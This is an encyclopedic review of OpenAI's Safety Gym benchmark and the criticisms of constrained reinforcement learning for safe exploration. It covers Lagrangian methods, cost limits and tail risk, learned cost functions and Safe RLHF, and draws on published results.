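# Criticisms of OpenAI's Safety Gym and of constrained reinforcement learning as an approach to safe exploration

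## What Safety Gym is, and the case its authors made for it

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring how much harm a machine-learning agent does while it learns. OpenAI released it on 21 November 2019 with a paper by three of its researchers, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm. The researchers proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's standard way of studying it, offered the robot tasks as a common test, and published the scores of five algorithms as baselines.

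Two years after the release, an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat, in *The limitations of AI safety tools*, that many researchers had used Safety Gym but that active development had stopped. Researchers continued to use its approach long afterward. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, and most later experiments run on their version. In *CRAX*, a faster benchmark from June 2026, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) credit Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium with giving the field its common tasks, and they keep the cost limit that OpenAI chose in 2019.

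### Trial and error, and the harm it can do

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes the state of its world at each step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes it so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody tells the agent in advance which actions are good, so it has to try them, and some will be bad.

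This does no damage inside a simulator, but it might in a factory. OpenAI gives the example of a robot arm that is learning to assemble widgets and begins by flailing at random, with people working nearby. A barrier around the arm would solve that problem, but barriers are less useful for systems that work in many different conditions. Ray and colleagues also had such systems in mind, including software that manages power grids or answers questions about medical emergencies.

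Most of RL's successes up to 2019, such as superhuman play at Go, had depended on simulators. Ray and colleagues considered safe exploration urgent because they expected training to move into the real world for problems centred on interaction with people or on very complex systems, where engineers would struggle to build good enough simulators. They allowed that techniques for transferring a policy from simulator to machine might reduce the problem. Ji and colleagues repeated the forecast almost word for word in 2023.

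### The constrained formulation

Constrained RL separates what the agent should achieve from what it should avoid. Its usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in, and A, the set of actions open to the agent
- P, the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- r, the reward function
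- c, the cost function, which gives the safety cost of each step
- d, the cost limit, a number that a person chooses

Write π for the policy, and rₜ and cₜ for the reward and the cost at step t. An episode is one run of a task from start to reset. Σ adds up all the steps of an episode, and E stands for the expected value, the average over all the episodes that π might produce. The agent's problem is then:

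maximise over π: E[Σ rₜ]

subject to: E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those that meet the limit. Extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the limit. A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own limit, and can also use other kinds of constraint, such as a cap on the probability of an episode with a very high cost. According to Tomilin and colleagues, though, researchers most often use a limit on the expected total cost.

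### The case against a fixed penalty

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the release, argues against this with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary RL, the designer sets the fine before training and doesn't change it. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy, even after the fines. In constrained RL, according to the post, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

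The paper makes two arguments from this. The first is that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. Achiam, Held and colleagues had already found evidence for this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ran up very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Any usable range lay between those values, and only repeated training would find it.

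More recent results support the same conclusion. Tomilin and colleagues compared an algorithm that subtracts cost from reward with one that adjusts the penalty during training, using eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The first ended under the cost limit in 50% of cases and the second in 96%, and the gap was widest on the harder levels.

The other argument is that an agent trained with a fixed penalty may end up with a safe policy but still do harm during training, which is the harm safe exploration is meant to limit. This is a sound objection to fixed penalties but weaker support for the CMDP, because the formula above includes no method for keeping costs down during training either. Ray and colleagues concede this, so their benchmark separately measures cost over the whole of training.

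They also appeal to engineering practice, where making a system safe largely means keeping it away from identified hazards. Safety requirements tend to have a point beyond which reducing the hazard further is no longer useful, and a limit expresses that point directly.

### How a Lagrangian method works

A CMDP states a problem without solving it. The commonest way to solve it is a Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint back into a penalty but lets the penalty move. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy, C(π) for its expected total cost, and λ for a penalty coefficient that is never negative. The method works with the quantity

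R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

and repeats the following cycle. The agent runs a batch of episodes under its current policy, and the algorithm records the average reward and cost. It changes the policy a little so as to increase the quantity above, with λ held still. Then it updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

where η is a small positive step size. Suppose that d is 25 and η is 0.01. If the latest batch averaged 65 units of cost per episode, λ goes up by 0.4 and unsafe steps become more expensive. If the batch averaged 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the agent can afford more risk in pursuit of reward. Once the cost settles at the limit, λ stops moving.

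The designer therefore still ends up with a penalty, but has to supply a different number. People can discuss what a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode means before training, which they cannot do for an exchange rate between reaching a goal and breaking a vase.

The method's weakness is its delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit and peaks only when cost has come back down. By then the agent is over-cautious, λ drifts down, and cost climbs again. They saw this oscillation, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Their remedy makes λ also respond to the current excess and to how fast cost is rising, and it damped most of the swings.

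Researchers are still building on the method and trying to fix its defect in 2026. *SGPC* (2026) starts from the same formula, with the same multiplier and limit, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents another controller for λ, intended to reduce oscillation during training.

### The benchmark

Every Safety Gym environment puts a robot in a cluttered arena and gives it a task. There are three robots. Point moves in two dimensions, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. The robots sense nearby objects through a simplified form of lidar.

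The three tasks are Goal (drive to a marked spot, then to the next one), Button (press whichever button is lit) and Push (move a box to a marked spot). Five kinds of element can make an arena unsafe:

- hazards, circles on the floor that the robot can cross but should not enter
- vases, light blocks that stand for fragile objects
- pillars, large fixed obstacles
- buttons, when the robot presses the wrong one
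- gremlins, objects that move around and that the robot must dodge

Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments used to compare algorithms. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route. The authors designed it this way because they thought popular RL benchmarks of the time required little generalisation.

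In the benchmark tasks the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, whatever it touched. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit d is 25, so an agent can pass with some unsafe steps in every episode. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds (independent repeats) per environment. They recorded three things:

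- final return, the average total reward per episode at the end of training
- final cost, the average total cost per episode at the end of training
- cost rate, all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps

A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. The authors admit that this measure is flawed because a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe episodes can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it, regardless of reward.

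### The baseline results

The five algorithms build on two standard RL methods, PPO and TRPO, which improve a policy in small steps and do not account for cost. Ray and colleagues ran each method with and without a Lagrangian penalty. The fifth algorithm was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues. CPO recalculates its penalty at every update to keep each new policy close to the limit.

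The table gives final scores relative to unconstrained PPO, so PPO always scores 1. "Violation" is how far the final cost exceeds the limit, divided by how far PPO's final cost exceeds it.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
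| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit almost perfectly but gave up three quarters of PPO's return. It lost more in the more cluttered environments, keeping 35% of PPO's return on level 1 and 13% on level 2. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its violation, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods under the authors' rule.

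That was a surprise, since in 2017 CPO had enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues blamed harder environments and approximation errors in CPO. They had also left out of CPO a component that predicts failures in advance, though Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO stayed close to the limit even without it. Implementation details also seem to matter. When Ji and colleagues ran their own version of PPO-Lagrangian on the level 1 Point tasks in 2023, it ended 50% over the limit on Goal and 32% over on Button, while OpenAI's original code stayed under the limit on both.

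The Lagrangian methods earned almost no return on Doggo, even though unconstrained PPO taught the robot to walk and reach goals, and constrained training worked tolerably with the simpler robots. A robot that completes no tasks can easily stay under a cost limit, so these methods' low constraint violation on Doggo does not show skill. The difficulty persisted in Safety-Gymnasium, where PPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's return on Doggo's level 1 Goal task, 1% on Button and 9% on Push.

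Three seeds are few for such comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on their own tasks, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three runs and 22% with five. The small difference between the two Lagrangian methods may therefore mean little, but the gap between them and CPO is large and spans 18 environments.

Critics have since disputed three parts of the authors' case. They question whether a limit on average cost measures safety at all, since it allows some harm and can hide rare disasters. They object, as the authors foresaw, that hand-written cost functions don't solve the problem of specifying what people want, but only move it from the reward to the constraint. And they doubt that experiments with simple simulated robots show much about real machines or advanced AI.

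## Whether a cost limit and an average measure safety

An agent passes Safety Gym's test if its final policy incurs no more than 25 units of cost per episode on average. Critics object to both the limit of 25 and the use of an average. Some also claim, incorrectly, that the benchmark ignores the harm an agent does while learning, though this complaint points to a real weakness.

### The choice of limit

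Ray and colleagues built cost functions into Safety Gym but no limits, because they thought a system's designer should set those. Their own experiments still needed a limit, and they used 25 in all 18 constrained environments without giving a reason for the number. Tomilin and colleagues use the same limit for tasks as different as steering around obstacles and walking with some feet off the ground.

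A single cost limit can be too loose. On two of the eight CRAX tasks, at the easiest level, PPO finished under the limit even though it ignores cost. In one task a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, and in the other a two-legged robot follows a path with hazard zones on it. Tomilin and colleagues accept that the limit constrains nothing on these tasks at this level, so the methods differ only in reward. But SAC, another standard RL method that ignores cost, exceeded the limit on the humanoid task, so whether the limit constrains anything also depends on the algorithm.

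The same limit can also be too strict. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set a different limit for each kind of task: 5 for robots that must run within a speed limit, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They argue that a uniform limit would be meaningless on easy tasks and impossible to meet on hard ones. To test this, they retrained their agents with a limit of 20 on every task. PPO-Lagrangian's return on Push fell from 4.77 to 1.81, and they report a similar drop on Button. Three of the four methods they compared then scored almost the same on Push. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, raising the limit from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return by only 7%.

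Adjusting limits in this way makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it weakens Ray and colleagues' argument for using limits. They wanted the limit to represent how much harm people will accept. A collision matters as much in Button as in Goal, so a limit that rises with the difficulty of the task mostly reflects what current algorithms can achieve.

Defenders can answer that the benchmark's limit is only a default. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each on every task. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward far more than raising it by 10 increased it. A designer with a real requirement can therefore impose it and measure how much reward is lost. However, the test covered only one algorithm, and 15 unsafe steps per episode is still a lenient standard.

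Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, have no objection to a positive limit on something like battery use or wear, but they think the only sensible limit is 0 where a single unsafe step could be a catastrophe. With a limit of 0, safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, because costs are never negative and the average can be 0 only if practically every episode has a cost of 0.

A cost limit of 0 is hard to train for. When CPO cannot find a nearby policy that meets the limit, it devotes the whole update to reducing cost. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the agent must enter a certain state to earn any reward, and one of the actions available there is harmful. CPO never raises the probability of entering that state, although it could have learned to enter and avoid the harmful action. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest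 possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost if the environment has finitely many states and actions and a zero-cost policy exists, but Safety Gym's robots have continuous states and actions. For the practical algorithm, they prove only that a small enough step in the chosen direction reduces cost.

### What an average can hide

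Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate the problem with a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 units in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is

(90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10

which is well under a limit of 25. A Lagrangian method would respond by relaxing. With the step size of 0.01 used earlier, λ would fall by 0.15, just as it would for a policy that cost exactly 10 every time.

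Tail cost, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), distinguishes the two policies. It is the average cost of the worst share of episodes, here the worst tenth. For 100 episodes with costs sorted from lowest to highest, C₁ to C₁₀₀, the formula is

tail cost = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10

The uneven policy has a tail cost of 100, and the steady one has a tail cost of 10. The worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the average cost, so a policy with a mean cost of 25 can have a tail cost of up to 250. A robot with that mean could even do something unsafe on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40, if it did nothing unsafe in the other 39.

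Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs by training five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and running each final policy for 100 new episodes. They called a policy tail-safe if its tail cost was no more than 25, and no policy met that standard. Tail costs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. The table gives six of the nine results. SAC-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty to SAC, and FOCOPS is related to CPO.

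| Algorithm | Task (Point robot) | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal, level 1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Goal, level 1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | Goal, level 1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal, level 2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Goal, level 2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | Button, level 1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |

These figures support the paper's title less well than they first appear to. Only CPO was safe on average, so the mean cost alone was enough to show that the other policies were unsafe. A second comparison, which included the Push task, produced two more policies with a low mean and a high tail, one with a mean of 20 and a tail of 204 and the other with a mean of 8 and a tail of 76. In all three cases the agent had learned to do very little of its task. The arithmetic shows that a competent navigation policy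 could have a dangerous tail despite a good average, but the experiments contain no clear example of one.

Training time may also matter. Tetteh and Fleming trained for 1 million steps. Ray and colleagues trained the same robot for 10 million in 2019, and their Lagrangian agents finished close to the limit on average. Most of the newer results come from three seeds, some from fewer, and each tail estimate comes from ten episodes.

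Their attempts to shrink the tail are more troubling for constrained RL. They tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on the level 1 Goal and Button tasks. One kind raised the penalty according to the worst recent episodes, and another showed the agent how much of its cost budget remained. As they penalised cost more strongly, the agents gave up the task and return fell towards zero, but the worst episodes were still dangerous, and on Goal the tail stayed above about 130.

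Results were much better for running robots. An algorithm that penalised estimated tail cost was tail-safe in every run on three of four tasks with a speed limit. On the fourth task, it was tail-safe in four of five runs and narrowly failed in the other, at 28.3. The algorithm still earned substantial returns. Ordinary Lagrangian methods could also be tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming trained them to a stricter average of 5 or 10, though they tried this with a single seed on only two tasks.

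The difference seems to depend on whether an agent can reliably be safe and productive in the same episode. On HalfCheetah, all the episodes that Tetteh and Fleming examined were within the limit and earned a high return. On Button, only 7% were within the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that navigation costs have such long tails because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position for the next few moments, so violations cluster. A robot that is running too fast, by contrast, can slow down. Tetteh and Fleming warn that they cannot isolate the cause, since every success was on a running task and every failure on a navigation task. They varied the number of hazards on the Goal task from one to sixteen, with one seed, but no setting was tail-safe.

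### Harm during training

Safety Gym does measure harm during training, through the cost rate. Ray and colleagues deliberately counted all cost in this rate, not only cost above the limit, because they reasoned that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk.

The weakness is that cost rate is another average. Ray and colleagues concede that a very long run can dilute a bad start. Their target is also lenient in absolute terms. An agent that exactly meets a cost rate of 0.025 over 10 million steps takes

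0.025 × 10,000,000 = 250,000

unsafe steps. For Doggo, which trains ten times as long, the figure is 2.5 million. Few people would let a real machine learn this way if an unsafe step meant hitting someone.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms they tested could not do much better. PPO, TRPO and CPO are all model-free, which means they learn from the outcomes of their actions without building a model to predict those outcomes. They also lack a replay buffer, a store of past experience to learn from again. According to the 2019 paper, such methods "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Ray and colleagues therefore recommend research on methods that have a memory or a predictive model.

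Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that neither final cost nor cost rate separates many brief violations from a few long ones. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which they calculate as follows:

1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
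2. For each batch of episodes, keep the highest of these values.
3. For each third of training, average the highest tenth of the batch values.

In an episode of 50 steps, a value of 0.6 means 30 unsafe steps in a row.

They tested this on a simple task of their own, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden region. The cost limit was 5. In one version of the task, final cost and EMCC put three algorithms in opposite orders:

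| Algorithm | Final cost | EMCC, middle third of training |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3.3 | 0.63 |
| CPO | 7.0 | 0.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 | 0.22 |

SAC-Lagrangian was the only one of the three to finish under the cost limit, but it also spent the longest unbroken periods in the forbidden region during training. In a harder version, CPO and another algorithm had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and the other algorithm's was 0.50.

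EMCC can also miss unsafe behaviour. TRPO-Lagrangian scored well because it had settled on a short route straight through the forbidden region. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues say that researchers should read EMCC alongside the cost curve. EMCC also treats duration as severity, so a violent collision that lasted one step would barely register. Their results come from only three seeds, but they do show that a low final cost is poor evidence that violations during training were mild.

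Tomilin and colleagues found the same on a larger scale, with ten seeds and 500 million training steps. They tracked how far four algorithms exceeded the limit throughout training. On a task in which a humanoid must walk without going too fast, all four finished under the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. One of these, P3O, exceeded it by an average of more than 25 units per episode, which is more than the limit itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed under the limit but barely learned the task.

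P3O also learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, but it had the worst violations on all but one of the tasks where any of the four algorithms broke the limit. A table of final scores would show its speed but not its violations. On two navigation tasks, every algorithm broke the limit noticeably. The researchers' explanation, which is close to the 2019 admission, is that an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

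### What the alternatives guarantee

Supporters of constrained RL can reply that the constraint in a CMDP doesn't have to be on average cost. Ray and colleagues themselves mentioned limits on tail cost, the probability of a high-cost episode and the cost in each state, and other researchers have tried to keep every episode within the cost limit. The table shows what an agent achieves by meeting each kind of constraint.

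| Constraint | What it guarantees if the agent meets it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | The average episode costs no more than the limit | A few episodes with very high cost |
| Probability of a costly episode | Such episodes are no more frequent than the chosen probability | Any amount of cost when one occurs |
| Tail cost | The worst share of episodes is within the limit on average | A single episode far above the limit |
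| Cost in each state | The expected cost of the next action is low everywhere | Small costs that add up over an episode |
| Almost-sure limit | Practically every episode is within the limit | Some harm in every episode |
| Zero expected cost | Practically no episode has any cost | Harm that the cost function leaves out |

Lowering the limit on average cost can also control the tail. If the mean is at most 2.5, the worst tenth must average at most 25, just as a mean of 25 allows the worst tenth to average as much as 250. The objection to averages therefore applies to common practice rather than to the formalism.

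All of these guarantees apply to a policy that meets the constraint, but training may not find one. Sauté RL aims to keep practically every episode within budget by adding the remaining budget to what the agent observes and replacing the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. In CRAX, a version of it finished under even the average limit in only 25% of cases. WCSAC, which penalises estimated tail cost, was tail-safe in every run on two of Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks but not on the other two, and its return was negative on one of the two where it succeeded.

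The controller that Stooke and colleagues designed to damp swings in the penalty helps reduce harm during training, but it doesn't guarantee that violations will stay below a given level. In CRAX, it produced smaller violations than the plain Lagrangian method on every task where either method broke the limit. Replay buffers, which Ray and colleagues had hoped would help, have a mixed record. Eckel and colleagues found that the longest unsafe runs generally became shorter over training for the two algorithms without a buffer. The three algorithms with a buffer showed no clear trend, and some got worse towards the end.

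A more direct approach is to stop an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous. In some experiments, a person has done this instead. Unlike a penalty, this approach can protect people starting with the first step of training, but how well it does so depends on how accurately the shield or person predicts the effects of an action. Wagner and colleagues note that shields usually need an accurate model of the environment and can take a lot of computation to run.

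Their own method aims for zero cost only in the finished policy. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no damage, and they exclude safe exploration from their scope. Ray and colleagues, by contrast, had proposed constrained RL largely for problems that would lack an adequate simulator.

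## Whether hand-written costs only move the problem

A policy with a cost of 0 can still do any harm that its cost function leaves out. In constrained RL, people usually write that function by hand, as they do the reward function in ordinary RL. Ray and colleagues set out a criticism based on this in their own paper. Designers sometimes write reward functions that look right but encourage the wrong behaviour, and they can make the same mistake with a cost function, for example by forgetting to penalise something dangerous. On this view, constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", where the alignment problem is how to make an AI system act as its users or designers intend.

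### What the benchmark leaves out

Safety Gym contains examples of the problem. In the level 1 Goal tasks, the arena has several hazards and one vase, but the robot incurs a cost only for entering a hazard. An agent could therefore hit the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety score. The level 1 Push tasks treat a pillar the same way, though at level 2 both kinds of collision incur a cost. Ray and colleagues document these omissions, so they aren't oversights. But a designer who had forgotten about vases would have written the same cost function, and no algorithm could learn from it that vases matter.

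The cost signal also doesn't reflect how serious a violation is. Every unsafe step adds the same cost towards a single limit, so in the Button tasks an agent that avoids the floor hazards can hit gremlins up to that limit. This would be unacceptable if the gremlins represented people and the hazards represented wet paint.

These are faults of the benchmark's settings more than of constrained RL. Safety Gym's software reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, and a CMDP can include a separate limit for each. Using separate costs and limits would make the specification more accurate, but would also give the designer more to specify.

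### What a constraint changes

The criticism has a formal version. If λ is fixed in the Lagrangian quantity R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), then λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises this quantity also maximises

E[Σ (rₜ − λcₜ)]

which is ordinary RL with a penalty. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that connects the two problems. If rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly under the limit, then the highest reward achievable within the limit equals

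min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)]

The criticism is correct to the extent that a constraint, like a fixed penalty, depends on a hand-written cost function. With a constraint, the designer chooses the cost limit d and the algorithm sets the penalty weight λ, but someone still has to specify what is harmful. Hitting the vase in Goal level 1 has a cost of 0, so no value of d or λ will protect it.

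The two problems are not interchangeable, though. Suppose an agent has a fast policy, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50 per episode, and a cautious one, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 25. The agent does best by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between them, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 25. The fast policy has the higher penalised reward if the penalty is below 0.12 per unit of cost, and the cautious one does if it is above 0.12. At exactly 0.12 both score 4, as does any mixture of the two. An agent that maximises penalised reward may therefore choose the fast policy and incur twice the permitted cost, even with the correct penalty, so the algorithm still has to check the cost against the limit.

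A limit also remains valid when the reward changes. Suppose the penalty is 0.2, so the cautious policy scores 4 and the fast one scores 0. If a new task doubles both rewards, the fast policy scores 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 10 and the cautious one scores 8, so the same penalty now favours the unsafe policy. The limit of 25 needs no adjustment. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) shows more generally that it can be impossible to find one penalty that works across several tasks, even when all their rewards are known.

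### The reply from 2019

Ray and colleagues pointed out that cost functions can be learned from human data instead of written by hand. They noted that researchers already learn reward functions this way, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer.

They also made two conjectures that they did not test experimentally. The first was that separating "do" from "don't" should make safety requirements easier to learn, because the learning algorithm has fewer possibilities to search. The second was that a learned prohibition should transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. For example, a reward learned for assembling widgets may not help much with assembling doodads, but a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs.

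### Learning costs from feedback

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested the basic proposal with an algorithm called RLSF. An evaluator looks at recorded segments of behaviour and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The algorithm gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the steps. The classifier can label harmless steps unsafe if they often occur near accidents, so the learned cost tends to be too high, which is safer than being too low. With enough feedback on every state and action, a policy that keeps the learned cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it.

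In 7 of 11 simulated environments, RLSF came within about 80% of the best PPO-Lagrangian run that had the true cost function. On Goal with the Point robot, its return was 24.7, compared with 26.2 for PPO-Lagrangian, and its cost was 35, below the limit of 40. However, Goal and Push required a label for every step because the robot touches obstacles only briefly.

Li and colleagues ask for less detailed feedback. Their evaluator compares two whole episodes and says whether each one is safe. These verdicts also take the place of the cost limit, so nobody has to choose a number. The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

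probability of preferring episode 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

where Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the estimated costs of the two episodes. Such a model can rank every episode correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Li and colleagues found that the standard model underestimates the long tail of costs in navigation tasks. Their own method, PbCRL, pushes the estimated cost of unsafe episodes further above the threshold.

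The table compares both models with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. Each cell gives the return and then the true cost.

| Task and limit | True cost function | PbCRL | Standard preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

PbCRL almost matched the agent with the true cost on Goal and Button, but its return on Push was a third lower. RLSF did much worse in this comparison, with a return of 5.8 on Goal and a negative return on Button. Li and colleagues attribute this to overestimated costs. RLSF did better on Goal in the 2024 paper, but with a looser limit and a label for every step, so more detailed feedback may explain part of the difference.

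Neither experiment answers the original criticism, because no people took part in the robot tasks. A program generated the labels from the true cost function, and Li and colleagues gave each method 20,000 error-free queries. The results show that an algorithm can recover a cost function someone has already written. If the same program had labelled episodes of Goal level 1, the learned cost would have ignored the vase too. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and recommend experiments with human subjects.

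### Learned costs for language models

Researchers have used human judgements to constrain language models. The standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) adapted it to constrained RL. They trained a reward model on preferences about helpfulness and a cost model on separate preferences about harmlessness, then used a Lagrangian method to balance the two. According to *Safe RLHF*, collecting the preferences separately avoids confusing crowd workers, who would otherwise have to rate a helpful but harmful answer on a single scale. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, an open language model, significantly more helpful and more harmless.

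Li and colleagues later compared methods on the same human-labelled data, using a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ordinary PPO had win rates of 60.7% for harmlessness and 72.5% for helpfulness, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF and 82.1% and 80.7% for PbCRL. This gives some support to separating what a model should do from what it shouldn't, although they call the experiment preliminary and another language model judged the answers.

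The problem of averages also arises in Safe RLHF. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, the original aim is to keep the cost of every possible response below a threshold, but that is hard with neural networks, so Safe RLHF limits the expected cost instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several attempts to improve on this. HC-RLHF requires the model to satisfy the constraint with high confidence, RAD constrains the distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces RL with supervised learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

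These methods differ mainly in how they enforce the constraint. The cost model in Safe RLHF still depends on what its labellers recognise as harmful, and they can overlook a harm just as a programmer can.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, want language models to learn safety rules from examples of good and bad behaviour. They tested the idea only on a grid of 25 rooms, described in text, with one dangerous room and later a second. With the learned constraint, an agent based on DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a dangerous room but reached the goal in only 20% of episodes. With a hand-coded constraint, it succeeded in 90% and averaged fewer than 0.1 violations per episode. The second dangerous room did not test whether the agent could apply an old rule to a new situation, because Chua and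 colleagues supplied new examples that reflected the change.

### Whether prohibitions transfer

Yue and colleagues come closest to testing the two conjectures from 2019. They compared two ways of learning from an expert's behaviour when the reward function is known: inferring a separate cost function, or inferring a correction to the reward. Their analysis shows how a correction can fail in a new environment. Suppose one path earns a reward of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and another earns 1 and is safe. The expert takes the safe path, so the algorithm might learn a correction of −1.5 for the unsafe state, which reduces the first path's value to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The unsafe path is worth 1 after the correction, so the agent takes it, whereas an outright ban on the unsafe state would still have worked.

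Yue and colleagues saw the same thing in four small gridworlds, where they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move. Agents with the transferred corrections became unsafe, while those with the transferred cost functions reached zero cost and matched the expert's reward. This supports the second conjecture, but the guarantee applies only to a cost limit of 0. With a positive limit, such as Safety Gym's 25, a learned cost function can also fail in a new environment, although it is still more robust to changes in reward than the corrections are.

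The evidence supported the first conjecture less well. The corrections took fewer samples to learn than a separate cost function, both in the gridworlds and in theory. The theoretical bound for the cost function is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much the agent values future rewards. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 100. But both methods start from a known reward, so neither matches the single learned reward that Ray and colleagues had in mind.

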